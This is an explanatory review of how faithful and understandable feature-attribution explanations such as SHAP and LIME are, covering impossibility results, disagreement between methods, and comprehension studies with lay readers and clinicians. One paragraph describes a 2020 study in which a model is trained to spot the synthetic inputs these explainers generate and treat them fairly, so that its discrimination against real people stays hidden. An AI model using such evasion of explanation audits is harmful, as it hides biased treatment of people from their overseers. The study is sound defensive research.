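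Altering the inputs and seeing how the prediction changes is an imperfect test of faithfulness. An X-ray with its highest-scoring areas blanked out is unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may change because the image is unusual. A stricter test removes the highest-scoring inputs from all the data, trains a new model, and checks whether accuracy falls further than after removing inputs at random. Each round requires training another model, so researchers have mostly used this test on a small scale.

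*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* recounts an episode from Passi and Jackson's fieldwork observing a company's data science team, which shows how plausibility can mislead an organisation. Managers judged a new model useful because its most heavily weighted factors matched their business intuitions. When other factors looked wrong to them, a data scientist replied that the model used complicated mathematics and could reveal things people did not know. It is hard to see what list of factors would have led the managers to reject the model, because familiar factors had counted in its favour and strange ones had not counted against it.

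### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2024) asked whether a user can infer from the scores alone how a model behaves near a particular case. For example, can the user tell whether the estimated risk rises or falls when potassium increases slightly from 2.9?

Their main theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. *Completeness* means the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference average. *Linearity* means if a model adds a separate effect for each input, each input gets the score it would have had on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, a method often used with neural networks. Integrated gradients adds up how steeply the output responds to each input along a path from a baseline case to the real one.

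The theorem also needs some reference cases to lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and a type of model flexible enough to bend sharply outside that range. Ordinary neural networks qualify. Under these conditions, for any rule that a user might apply to the scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose the rule is meant to detect that risk rises with potassium. Sensitivity is the probability that it outputs "rises" when the risk rises, and specificity is the probability that it outputs "falls" when the risk falls. Each is the worst case over all models whose predicted risk moves in that direction near the patient. A coin toss gets 0.5 on each, which already reaches the limit.

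Two models can give potassium the same score even if their predicted risks move in opposite directions as potassium rises. In this example, both models predict a risk of 18% at a reading of 2.9 and average 12% over the reference group, so both give potassium a score of +6. As potassium rises from 2.7 to 3.1, however, risk falls in one model and rises in the other. A flexible model can have either slope near the patient's reading because its predictions at other patients' readings can keep the average at 12%. The two charts are identical, so training readers would not help them tell the models apart.

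This result describes the worst case, which may not be typical of the models hospitals use, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard data sets, five tabular and three of images. They trained ten neural networks on each, changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the scores correctly predicted if the output would rise or fall, or if it would change much at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

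None of the data sets contained patient records, and the tabular models were small neural networks, so the results may not apply to the tree-based models common in hospitals. The tests were also about small changes, while SHAP compares a case with the whole reference group. This mismatch is part of the paper's argument, because people do use SHAP to answer questions about small changes.

The theorem does not cover every case. Scores for a linear model show how it behaves, and gradients are reliable for very small changes. The most useful exception for a practitioner is to query the model directly. In one calculation with 10 inputs and a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs of the model were enough to detect a meaningful response more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A question about one input takes far fewer runs. Ten runs with potassium set between 2.5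 and 7 would reveal the U-shaped curve that the bar does not show.

### Unfaithful and unstable scores

The conclusions above are unsupported even when the software computes the scores perfectly. Researchers have also found scores that describe the model inaccurately, or that change when they should stay the same.

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks for heat maps. In one, researchers replace a trained network's weights with random numbers, and in the other, they train a network on images with shuffled labels. The map should change in both cases, because the network has lost what it had learned or never learned anything useful. Sarpong and Commey report that maps from a method called guided backpropagation failed both checks, while plain gradient maps passed. The evidence for Grad-CAM was mixed and varied with the version. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since a map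 can respond to the weights and still not help a radiologist.

Heat maps can also be fragile. Researchers have substantially altered the map by making almost invisible changes to an image, while the prediction stayed nearly the same. Methods that work by altering the inputs, such as LIME, have a similar weakness. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, cites evidence that they give less consistent explanations than gradient methods after small changes to a case.

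Different methods can also disagree about the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods on four data sets. One was COMPAS, which has seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants and a label for their risk of reoffending. The researchers scored how similarly each pair of methods ranked these seven inputs, with 1 for identical rankings and negative numbers for rankings that tended to run in opposite directions. When the methods explained a neural network's predictions, 10 of the 15 pairs had negative scores for several defendants. On news articles, where each word is an input, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words.

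Some methods did agree. When LIME and a version of SHAP scored whole regions of a photograph, their rankings had a correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting charts to people who worked with or studied these methods. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

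In tests for *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's scores for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's because of random sampling, so some apparent disagreement between the two may be noise. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) attributes other differences to the type of model. Its experiments used only SHAP, and the scores differed even between models that made the same predictions. If two models both predict that a patient is at high risk but their charts show different reasons, each chart may be a correct account of its own model, but neither can show which reasons matter in medicine.

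In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed that a developer can deliberately hide discrimination from LIME and SHAP. They built models that discriminated against a protected group but received harmless-looking explanations, by exploiting the artificial cases that both methods create. For example, if a model uses height, weight and body mass index, mixing values from different people could produce someone who is 1.6 metres tall, weighs 120 kilograms and has a body mass index of 20, when the correct figure is about 47. A developer can train a model to detect such impossible cases and treat them fairly while discriminating against real people. The explanation then largely reflects how the model treats the impossible cases. The study shows that a dishonest supplier could hide discrimination this way, but it isn't evidence that any supplier has.

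### The defence of a well-specified question

Sarpong and Commey answer many of these criticisms by arguing that a score is meaningful only relative to a stated question. If the scores change with the reference group, the method is working correctly, because changing the group changes the question. In their view, researchers go wrong when they conceal the choice of group or present one set of scores as the only true one. They also see no reason to expect gradients and SHAP to rank features the same way, because a gradient measures the response to a tiny change and SHAP measures a difference from an average. Before declaring a real conflict, a researcher should check that both methods explain the same output, use the same inputs and reference cases, and have taken enough samples.

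This addresses much of what Krishna and colleagues found, but it is less convincing for the reruns by Hwang and colleagues, where a new sample of reference cases was enough to change the top factor even though the question stayed the same.

Critics and defenders agree on more than readers might expect from the word "impossibility". Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend starting from a precise task, then choosing a method that addresses it. Günther and colleagues suggest adding information about how simple or stable the model is, because SHAP can become informative once the user knows the model belongs to a restricted class.

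But a SHAP score is not advice, even when it answers a clear question. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* points out that each score averages several partial comparisons, so it may not equal the effect of any single change. In the first worked example, blood pressure scored 15 points, but if the software replaced only the patient's blood pressure with other people's readings and kept the high lactate, the average estimate would fall by 20 points, from 45% to 25%.

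The nurse with the damaged sample can still use the chart. If the software fills the blanks by mixing and computes the scores exactly, a nonzero potassium score proves that the model's output depends on potassium somewhere in the range the software compared. That is reason enough to question an estimate based on a bad potassium reading. To find out how much the damaged sample affected the estimate, the nurse needs to get a new potassium result and run the model again.

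## Comprehension tests with people who have no machine-learning training

An out-of-scope inference is a conclusion that a reader draws from an explanation that lacks the information to support it, such as "This bar points right, so the patient's potassium should come down." Many comprehension tests cannot detect such mistakes because they contain only questions about what the chart displays. A reader can answer all of those correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about potassium. To measure the error, researchers have to include questions that cannot be answered from the chart and see whether people notice that they can't.

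### Two hundred readers of faithful explanations

Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2025), ran such a test online with 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom reported no knowledge or negligible knowledge of machine-learning algorithms. Participants read about a home health system that uses seven measurements, such as glucose, age and body mass index (BMI), to classify people as being at high or low risk of a chronic disease. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation, each for a different disease and a different person:

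- *Feature importance:* a bar chart of how much the model relies on each measurement overall.
- *Decision surface:* a map of how one person's result changes as two of the measurements vary.
- *Counterfactual:* a sentence stating, for example, that the person would have been at low risk with a glucose of 150 and a BMI of 30.
- *Model architecture:* the model itself, as an equation or a decision tree.

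Each explanation came with two statements, one that participants could judge from the explanation and one that they could not. Participants marked each as true, false or "cannot infer from the explanation". For the bar chart, one statement they could judge was that the model uses all seven measurements and relies most on glucose. One they could not judge was that a higher BMI and insulin level would raise the predicted risk, because the chart's global scores don't show whether a measurement raises or lowers the risk.

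| Explanation | Correct when the explanation had the answer | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | about 27% |

The paper gives a number only for the last column (39%) and plots the rest, so the other three figures are estimates from its regression results. On feature importance, people did worse than the 33% that picking among the three answers at random would give.

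All of these errors were misreadings of accurate explanations. The researchers used two models simple enough to read directly, a logistic regression and a decision tree, and took the explanations from the models' own workings. The bars for the logistic regression, for example, showed the sizes of the model's weights without their plus or minus signs, yet most people still inferred from them whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction.

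People presumably inferred the direction from the common knowledge that excess weight raises the risk of diabetes. A reader who marked the statement as true may have been right about the model and wrong only in thinking that the chart showed it. This mistake does little harm when the model matches common knowledge. But readers who fill in the direction themselves will not notice when a model has learned something strange, which is when they most need the explanation.

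Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When the explanation contained the answer, people who got it right were more confident than people who got it wrong. But for the bar chart's out-of-scope statement, those who wrongly chose true or false were more confident than those who correctly chose "cannot infer". Across all four explanations, average confidence was somewhat lower on the out-of-scope statements (67 versus 72), so people did sense some difference, but for the bar chart alone there was no significant difference.

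A more innocent explanation for the confidence result is that some people may use "cannot infer" to mean "I don't know", so those who choose it would be less confident. But less confident participants chose it 1.95 times in eight statements, hardly more than the average of 1.875, which counts against this explanation. A better test would offer separate answers for "the chart does not show this" and "I am not sure".

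People may also avoid "cannot infer" because quiz questions normally have an answer. Participants chose it for an average of 1.875 of the eight statements, which Xuan and colleagues took as a sign that they were not using it as a lazy default. But it was the correct answer to four of the eight, so people used it too little. Reluctance alone cannot explain this pattern, because reluctant readers who understood the explanations would still choose "cannot infer" in the right places. Combining the average with the table shows that participants chose it for about 28% of the statements where it was right and about 19% of those where it was wrong, so they could barely tell the two kinds of statement apart.

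The paper's title refers to a further claim that explanations people find easy are also more misleading. Participants rated the bar chart and the decision surface as easiest, and both have low scores in the last column, but neither scored significantly worse there than the model architecture, which people found hardest. Only the counterfactual stood out. Each score rests on one out-of-scope statement per model, and another statement might have given a different rate. The gap between the two columns is much better established than the ranking of the four explanations.

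### Nine interviews about a credit score

In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (explainable AI), Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) proposed pairing explanations so that one might fill in what the other leaves out. In their example, cholesterol has the highest score in a prediction of heart attack risk, and a reader concludes that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual could add that slightly lower blood pressure together with more exercise would change the prediction. The paper did not test the idea on readers.

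A year later, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card at some point and had no formal training in machine learning. The case was an applicant called Alex, who wanted a higher credit limit and had received a score of 31 from a neural network. Participants saw three explanations of the score, one at a time: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how Alex's score would change if one input varied. For each explanation, the interviewer asked the same four questions:

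1. Which three inputs had the biggest impact on the score?
2. Did Alex's current value of a given input raise or lower the score?
3. If that value increased, would the score go up or down?
4. What could Alex change to reach a score of 50?

Readers can answer only the first two questions from a SHAP chart, and all nine people answered those correctly. Four then used the bars to answer the third question, and three used them to answer the fourth. One of them reasoned that three inputs had counted against Alex, so "their values were low and we need to increase them". As with potassium, the sign does not show whether to raise or lower the input.

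The other explanations led to more of these errors. Seven people thought the inputs named in the counterfactual were the most important. All nine judged an input's importance by the shape or size of its curve and assumed that Alex's curves would apply to other applicants.

Next, participants saw all three explanations together on a dashboard. The explanations collectively contained the answers to all four questions, but seeing them together did not reliably correct the earlier mistakes. Participants tended to pick one favourite explanation and use it for every question. One had ranked the inputs by their curves, found a similar ranking in the SHAP chart, and took this as proof that curves show importance. Another had read the SHAP chart correctly when it was the only one available, but on the dashboard could not see what its increases and decreases were for and went back to the curves.

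A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did not reliably help either. It gave people the right information but did not point out that their earlier interpretation was wrong. One participant asked it about the SHAP chart, received a global ranking that differed from Alex's, and was confused.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", after the "leaky abstractions" of software design. A good abstraction lets people use something without knowing its inner workings, as a car's pedals let people drive without understanding the engine. An abstraction leaks when its users need to know those workings after all. A SHAP chart hides the comparison behind each score, and whether that makes it leaky depends on the question. Readers can tell which input lowered Alex's score the most without knowing the comparison, but they need it to tell whether raising that input would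 help. Without it, they answer with a plausible rule of their own, such as "negative means too low".

This account fits the interviews, but it comes from nine people discussing one applicant, and they gave their reasons only after they had answered. The questions also invited answers, since someone asked which three inputs had the biggest impact will probably name three. The dashboard stage is stronger evidence that people believed their own rules, because they had the right chart in front of them and didn't need to guess. The basic error also appeared in a later experiment with 316 people (covered in the section on displays and training), where those who saw only a SHAP chart recognised 28.7% of the out-of-scope questions.

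Earlier work had also found that people assume one applicant's explanation applies to everyone. In 2021, Chromik and colleagues studied how people read local explanations built from scores that add up, such as SHAP's. According to Xuan and colleagues, users drew conclusions about the whole model from single cases and overestimated how much they had understood. Chromik and colleagues attributed this to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to believe they understand something in far more detail than they do. People usually discover the illusion when asked to explain the thing step by step, which a doctor reading a chart on a ward seldom has to do.

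### How readers turn bars into predictions

In another common test, people predict the model's output without seeing it. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 20 undergraduates think aloud while they did this for cases with five inputs each, such as wines a model had labelled as high or low quality. Sometimes the students saw signed bars, which showed the label each input favoured. At other times they saw unsigned bars, which showed only how much each input counted, or no explanation.

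With signed bars, every student added up the bars, at least roughly, and chose the label with the larger total. Unsigned bars led to a mixture of strategies. The researchers then repeated the task online with 335 people, wrote a small computer model of each strategy, and checked which one best reproduced each person's answers. The shares for people who were looking at unsigned bars varied across the three data sets:

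- 37–39% guessed a direction for each bar from earlier cases and added them up.
- 22–35% ignored the bars and relied on a few inputs that they thought mattered in general.
- 18–37% looked at the inputs with the longest bars and recalled earlier cases with similar values.
- 3–7% looked for patterns in the bars alone and ignored the patient-style readings beside them, such as how high the alcohol level was.

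These shares exclude the 14.2% of participants whose answers looked random. They are also inferred from patterns of answers, because nobody asked the online participants how they reasoned.

People with signed bars did best, but they could largely get the answer by summing the bars, because SHAP scores account for the whole prediction. They didn't need to know what any input meant. Bin Rawshan and colleagues ran a fairer test by taking the bars away. People who had practised with either kind of bar still tended to outperform people who had never seen an explanation, so they had learned something about the model. But only 32–65% of those who had practised with signed bars still seemed to be weighing up the inputs. The rest went back to relying on a few inputs that they thought mattered.

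### Correct explanations that half the readers could not use

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, designed a task in which the explanation showed people where to look but did not give them the answer. They recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree and about a third with a technical background. Each participant saw a jagged curve and predicted whether an AI would label it A or B. A heat map over the curve marked the stretch that the AI had supposedly used. A peak in the relevant stretch meant A and a valley meant B. Participants were told the AI's answer in each of 20 practice rounds, but not in the 20 test rounds that followed.

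The researchers created the curves and labels themselves instead of using a real AI, so they knew exactly which stretch mattered and could shift the colours away from it by a set amount. With the colours fully on target, people predicted 69% of the labels correctly, against 50% for a coin toss. When 85% of the coloured stretch was on target they got 62.5%, at 70% they got 54%, and at 55% they got 52.5%. Faithfulness clearly matters, and most of the benefit had gone by the time 30% of the highlight was in the wrong place. The first drop, from 69% to 62.5%, is less certain, because it is compatible both with no true loss and with a loss of almost 15 points.

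The result for the fully correct explanations is more worrying. Of the 51 people who saw them, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test rounds right, while many of the others scored close to chance. Afterwards, only 12 of the 23 could name the rule about peaks and valleys. Nine described a wrong rule and two described none. Some of these 11 may have learned the pattern but been unable to put it into words, which is hard to do for an abstract curve.

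Asking people whether they understood would not have revealed much of this. Of the people given correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 37% of those given the worst explanations, although their predictions were barely better than chance. People's ratings were somewhat related to their scores when the explanations were fully correct, but mostly unrelated when they were not. A hospital that surveys its staff about a new chart could therefore get reassuring answers even if the chart is unfaithful.

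### Technical training as protection

People who build models misread these explanations too. Kaur and colleagues' *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) found widespread misuse of explanation tools among data scientists, according to the summary by Xuan and colleagues. The same summary cites Collaris and colleagues, who found that practitioners' expectations of local scores did not always match the methods' assumptions.

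Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, tested 46 people with experience in machine learning or data science, 34 of whom had never used explanation tools. They showed 24 participants LIME charts and the other 22 participants SHAP charts for a model that sorts homes into low, medium and high prices. They named the inputs F1 to F5 because people in a trial run had interpreted the charts using their own ideas about things like crime rates.

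After studying explanations for three homes, participants predicted the model's output for two new homes, both of which the model had misclassified. SHAP users were right in 15 of 44 answers (34%) and LIME users in 20 of 48 (42%). Guessing at random among the three price categories would give 33%. Many SHAP users worked out the home's true price category but did not foresee that the model would get it wrong, which suggests that explanations may not help people anticipate a model's errors.

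The researchers then showed participants examples of the model's mistakes and other borderline cases, with explanations, and asked about the same two homes again. The success rates rose to 52% for SHAP and 65% for LIME. Some of that gain may come from practice, since participants had already seen the homes.

Participants also misjudged their own performance here. In an earlier task, 15 of the 20 people asked said that the second of two homes was easier than the first, but none of the 15 correctly answered the questions about the second home. SHAP users also misjudged the size of the effects because the software stretched the bars to fill the plot. Even a home whose inputs all had tiny scores had long bars, and people who overlooked the numbers on the axis thought the effects were strong.

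In the 200-person test, participants with a background in science or technology gave better answers about what the explanations showed, but they were not significantly better at recognizing what the explanations left out. Participants with more education scored slightly higher on both. We cannot tell from this test how much expertise in machine learning would help, because only seven of the 200 participants rated their knowledge of it as at least moderate.

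### From test scores to decisions at work

Tests on online volunteers could overstate or understate how often doctors and loan officers would misread these explanations. Most of the experiments deliberately excluded professional knowledge by using wines, abstract curves or unnamed inputs. Medical knowledge will prevent some of the worst inferences, since a doctor would never lower an already low potassium of 2.9 because of a bar on a chart. It may encourage others, because an expert can more easily think of a reason why a factor the model uses might be making the patient ill. None of these tests measured which effect is larger.

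The volunteers may also have been better prepared than real users. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded 165 people who failed their comprehension questions, about a third of those who took them. Hospitals don't screen their staff this way when they install a risk model. Professionals, however, will see the same display hundreds of times and may learn from it if someone tells them when they have misread it. Baer and colleagues gave participants feedback after every practice round, but only the group with fully correct explanations rose clearly above chance during practice.

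None of these studies had people decide whether to follow a model that might be wrong, so a high score does not show that someone will make better decisions. Baer and colleagues treat the ability to predict a model's output as a minimum requirement, and accept that it may not carry over to decisions made jointly with the model.

How much a low comprehension score matters depends on what the person needs the explanation for. The nurse with the damaged potassium sample only has to see that potassium has a long bar, and all nine people in the credit interviews could read a SHAP chart that well. A refused loan applicant wants to know what to change, and people try to work that out from the chart even though it doesn't contain that information.

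## What clinicians say they understand in interviews and surveys

Researchers who study doctors and nurses mostly ask for their opinions instead of testing their understanding. They show a chart, then ask whether it is clear, whether it builds trust and what is missing. Even asking for opinions is uncommon. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cite a review of 213 cardiac studies in which almost half did not evaluate their explanations and only 11% used feedback from healthcare professionals.

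### Praise for the chart

Haas and colleagues interviewed twelve cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that uses seven blood values to warn when a patient's heart failure is about to worsen. Everyone saw the same patient's risk with three explanations: a SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactuals, and an Anchors rule, which lists a few conditions that are enough to produce the prediction. The interviewer briefly explained how to read each display before asking about it.

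Twelve of the 15 ranked the SHAP chart first, and 14 said something positive about how it helped them understand the prediction. But one cardiologist with 25 years' experience said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is", and the researchers recorded that seven people were confused about the chart. At least six participants therefore both praised the chart and were confused by it. Haas and colleagues report that a brief explanation cleared up the confusion over labels and units. None of their interview questions had participants interpret a bar afterwards, so we can't tell whether the explanation worked.

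Another cardiologist said the chart would inform medication dosing and prompt a search for anaemia or iron deficiency. Haas and colleagues present this remark as a point in the chart's favour. Looking for anaemia is a sensible response to a low haemoglobin reading, with or without a chart, but using the chart for dosing is harder to justify because a SHAP bar does not show what a drug would do. The cardiologists were more careful with the counterfactuals. One warned that a row with higher haemoglobin and lower risk might prompt someone to give a transfusion, which would be a mistake. The haemoglobin bar could prompt the same mistake, but the paper quotes no such warning about it.

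Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, surveyed 39 nurses and physicians at two American university health systems. Each participant saw five invented patients whom a neural network had flagged as likely to die or need intensive care within a day. For each patient, they saw an attribution, a counterfactual and a rule, in random order, and rated their agreement that they understood each one from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Attributions averaged 0.88, counterfactuals 0.67 and rules 0.66. The differences were no longer significant in a closing questionnaire about each type of explanation in general.

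The attribution was harder to read than these ratings suggest. Brown and colleagues used integrated gradients, compared each patient with the median of 100 others, then standardised the scores. In their example, the patient's oxygen setting scored 4.5, meaning it raised the risk by 4.5 standard deviations more than the average input did. A score of zero means an average contribution, not no effect. Because these patients' risks were well above the comparison patient's, the average contribution was positive, so an input that raised the risk slightly could have a negative score. Participants had read a description of how to interpret the display, but Brown and colleagues did not ask them what 4.5 meant.

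Participants' ratings of their own understanding also partly reflected their attitude towards such models. They rated their understanding of the explanations 0.34 points higher for each extra point of trust in the models they reported at the start, although the statistical evidence for this was weak.

For the one measurement that wasn't a rating, Brown and colleagues asked participants to list the five features that best showed the patient was at risk, and let them revise the list after each explanation. Participants changed an average of 0.81 entries after seeing attributions, compared with 0.68 after rules and 0.54 after counterfactuals. So the explanations influenced some people's thinking. But the lists had no correct answer, and a change might have been an improvement or a mistake.

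### The ALS survey and its written explanations

Respondents to an earlier survey were less enthusiastic. In *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life*, Antoniadi, Galvin and colleagues (2022) built a tool to identify people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a fatal nerve disease) who may have a low quality of life. It uses only three facts: the patient's age when the disease began, their difficulty breathing when lying flat, and their main carer's employment status before becoming a carer. The first version showed SHAP scores as a force plot, with pink segments for facts that raise the estimate and blue segments for facts that lower it.

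The researchers invited all 28 members of a Dublin clinic's team to try the tool, and eight answered the survey.

| Does the display or explanation help you … | Disagree | Neutral | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| understand the predictions? | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| rationalise the predictions? | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| justify your decisions to others? | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| trust the predictions? | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| decide what to do? | 1 | 5 | 2 |

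Nobody strongly agreed with any of these, even though the SHAP chart had only three inputs, which is about as simple as one gets. Antoniadi and colleagues concluded that clinicians also needed "verbal" explanations, meaning written sentences on the screen. They replaced the force plot with a bar chart, described each factor's effect in words, and added an optional global chart. They did not survey the team again, so the paper has no evidence that the sentences helped.

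One respondent had asked for such sentences and suggested that they explain how the factors influence the patient's quality of life, for example that the carer's employment has the greatest impact. This goes beyond the chart, which shows only how the factors influence the model's estimate. The new wording only partly prevents this misreading, because it now describes some factors as "associated with" a lower risk but still describes others as increasing it.

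### Checking the factors against prior belief

Clinicians in nearly all these studies judged an explanation by whether its main factors were the ones they would have chosen. Ten of the 15 German participants said the SHAP chart matched their experience or their view of the case. One had expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, to come first, and it did. But the study's design partly produced this match, because two cardiologists, each with more than 40 years' experience, had checked the case and its explanations for plausibility before the interviews.

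*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) found the same habit among clinical psychologists at a Danish online therapy clinic. The psychologists thought aloud while using a model that suggests one of four treatments from a patient's questionnaire answers. They valued seeing the factors for and against each suggestion because that resembled their own reasoning. Kelly and colleagues also note that people are often willing to trust an AI whose judgements match their own, whether or not those judgements are correct.

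In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians rated SHAP charts on seven items. The highest average, 4.60 out of 5, was for how well the ranking fit clinical experience and established principles. The review *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* describes doctors who were comfortable with a psychiatric tool partly because its recommendations "never surprised" one of them. But such a tool is mainly valuable when the doctor would otherwise have been wrong, and in those cases its recommendations should be surprising.

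A familiar list of factors should reassure a doctor more if wrong predictions rarely come with one. Suppose a model is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and familiar factors top the list in 760 of the 800 correct predictions and 180 of the 200 wrong ones. Of the 940 predictions with familiar lists, 81% are right, compared with 80% of all predictions, so the doctor learns almost nothing from seeing a familiar list. If only 60 of the wrong predictions had familiar lists, 93% of the predictions with such lists would be right, and it would be worth checking whether the list is familiar. None of the studies here measured these rates for a real model.

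The check works best when a model has learned something that contradicts solid medical knowledge and the mistake is large enough to notice. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from prostate cancer. Two models of survival after treatment could predict better chances for a patient at a more advanced stage when nothing else changed, the opposite of what any oncologist would expect. The researchers asked clinicians which inputs should move the prediction in only one direction, then trained a model constrained by those rules. It performed as well as the unconstrained one, so accuracy figures alone would not have revealed the error.

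Clinicians then saw how the two models had reached their predictions for individual patients. The more differently the models treated a patient, the more apparent the difference was to the clinicians. Smaller faults are therefore easier to miss, and even a large one can go unnoticed in a single bar chart. For a man with stage 3 cancer, the bar for cancer stage might point towards lower survival simply because stage 3 is worse than the average stage. It could point the same way in a model that wrongly rated stage 3 as safer than stage 2.

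The check mostly provides only reassurance when the error has nothing to do with which factors the model uses. A model can rely on all the right blood tests and still be wrong because a test result is inaccurate, because the record lacks something important, or because a patient with a 20% risk was among the one in five who have the predicted outcome. Sound knowledge can also lead a doctor to reject a useful model, as it might in the breakfast example.

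The nurse with the damaged potassium sample made a more useful check by comparing the chart with a fact about the patient instead of with general medical knowledge. This kind of check can catch an error even when every factor on the list is familiar.

To check a tool's result against an explanation, readers need to know something about the factors it lists. Researchers interviewed 13 clinicians at hospitals in Austria, Germany and Italy about a planned tool for detecting cachexia, a dangerous wasting of the body, in people with lung cancer. They showed the clinicians a SHAP display for an imaginary patient, with factors measured from scans, such as torso fat and the size of particular muscles. Seven said they were familiar with the factors and five said they were partly familiar, but several turned out to know little more than the names. Most of the 13 had called an explanation essential,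 and one wanted it in order to catch a wrongly entered weight. But when asked whether they could use the display to judge the tool's result, ten said no. The only two who said yes were specialists in nuclear medicine, who work with such scans, rather than doctors who treat these patients.

### Two explanations for the same alert

When clinicians check the listed factors against their experience, the result may depend on which explanation method the software uses. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) tested how seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units reacted to such differences. The tool predicts up to eight hours ahead that a hospital's early-warning score will raise an alarm. For each of two patients, participants saw two lists of the three main factors, produced by different methods. For the first patient,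 one list began with the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, and the other left it out. For the second, both lists included the triggering sign but ranked it differently.

Few of them minded the disagreement if the alert was accurate. Six expressed more trust in accurate predictions than in accurate explanations. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, because staff would have to examine the patient and work out the cause anyway. This is a good argument for alerts that only prompt staff to check on the patient, but it doesn't help a doctor who wants to use the factors to decide whether an alert can wait.

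Nobody at the bedside knows whether an alert meets the condition of being accurate, either. Both alerts in the interviews were correct, but in practice a doctor who gets an alert eight hours early has to decide what to do before finding out whether it is correct. The interviews therefore don't show how clinicians would react to two conflicting explanations of a false alarm, which is when a good explanation would matter most.

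Some participants who did choose between the lists used the same test as the German cardiologists. One senior doctor preferred a list because it "fits with my ground truth". A doctor's experience is a better guide than the arbitrary rules that Krishna and colleagues found among practitioners, but doctors who rely on it will favour the method that agrees with them, which may not be the one that describes the model correctly.

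Rahman and colleagues see a benefit in disagreement between methods, because it led participants to scrutinise the output. This benefit depends on the software showing both lists, since a reader who sees only one cannot tell that another method would have given different reasons.

### What clinicians ask for instead

Feature attributions leave out much of what clinicians ask for. For example, a German heart failure nurse wanted normal ranges on the SHAP chart. These are easy to add and would help readers interpret the blood values, but the display would also have to make clear that the bars are measured from the reference group, not from the normal ranges.

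Requests for trends were more common. Ten of the 14 Australian participants wanted actionable data, such as how vital signs were changing, instead of isolated routine figures. A German cardiologist said that a risk of 83% means little on its own, but that a tenfold rise would be a reason to call the patient immediately. The prototype's model was trained on single laboratory results and did not account for trends, so a chart of its inputs could not show them. Showing the trend beside the prediction would give the doctor an additional reason to overrule the model.

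Clinicians also want to know how far they can rely on the model. For *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 Dutch clinicians from fields including surgery, radiology and general practice. Each received an information sheet and discussed a simple made-up example with SHAP scores, counterfactuals and rules. Participants tended to prefer the scores, which they found quick and intuitive. But one wondered whether complex decisions were really that simple, and another found such a short list of reasons almost "not believable". About half asked, without prompting, about the model's background, such as its training data, sample size and how the developers had validated it. Some also wanted to see how certain each prediction was, and six of the Australian participants wanted information about certainty or possible bias. The Danish psychologists wanted regular evaluation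 results to maintain their trust.

In interviews that Antoniadi and colleagues later used to design their survey, Tonekaboni and colleagues found that clinicians want to know where a model may fall short. Attributions can't show this, because they explain every prediction in the same way, even for types of patients the model usually gets wrong.

Clinicians most want help deciding what to do next. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use the output and act on it in their own work, while the experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians also reported having little legal or organisational support for responding to uncertainty or errors. A nurse who suspects that a prediction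 is wrong needs to know whom to tell and what the hospital will allow, and a feature-attribution chart cannot provide that information.

Some of the clinicians' requests conflict. In the American survey, 30 of 39 participants preferred a short list of the most important factors, but 18 wanted several types of explanation together. Eight of the 15 German participants also favoured combinations. Clinicians may find combinations useful, but in the credit-score interviews a dashboard with three explanations did not reliably correct people's mistakes.

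### How many of these studies tested understanding

Eight of the interview and survey studies described here showed clinicians an explanation and asked what they thought of it, but none scored whether the clinicians interpreted it correctly. Vallon and colleagues' experiment came closer to an objective measure by checking whether clinicians could detect differences between two models, but detecting differences is not the same as knowing what a bar in an explanation means.

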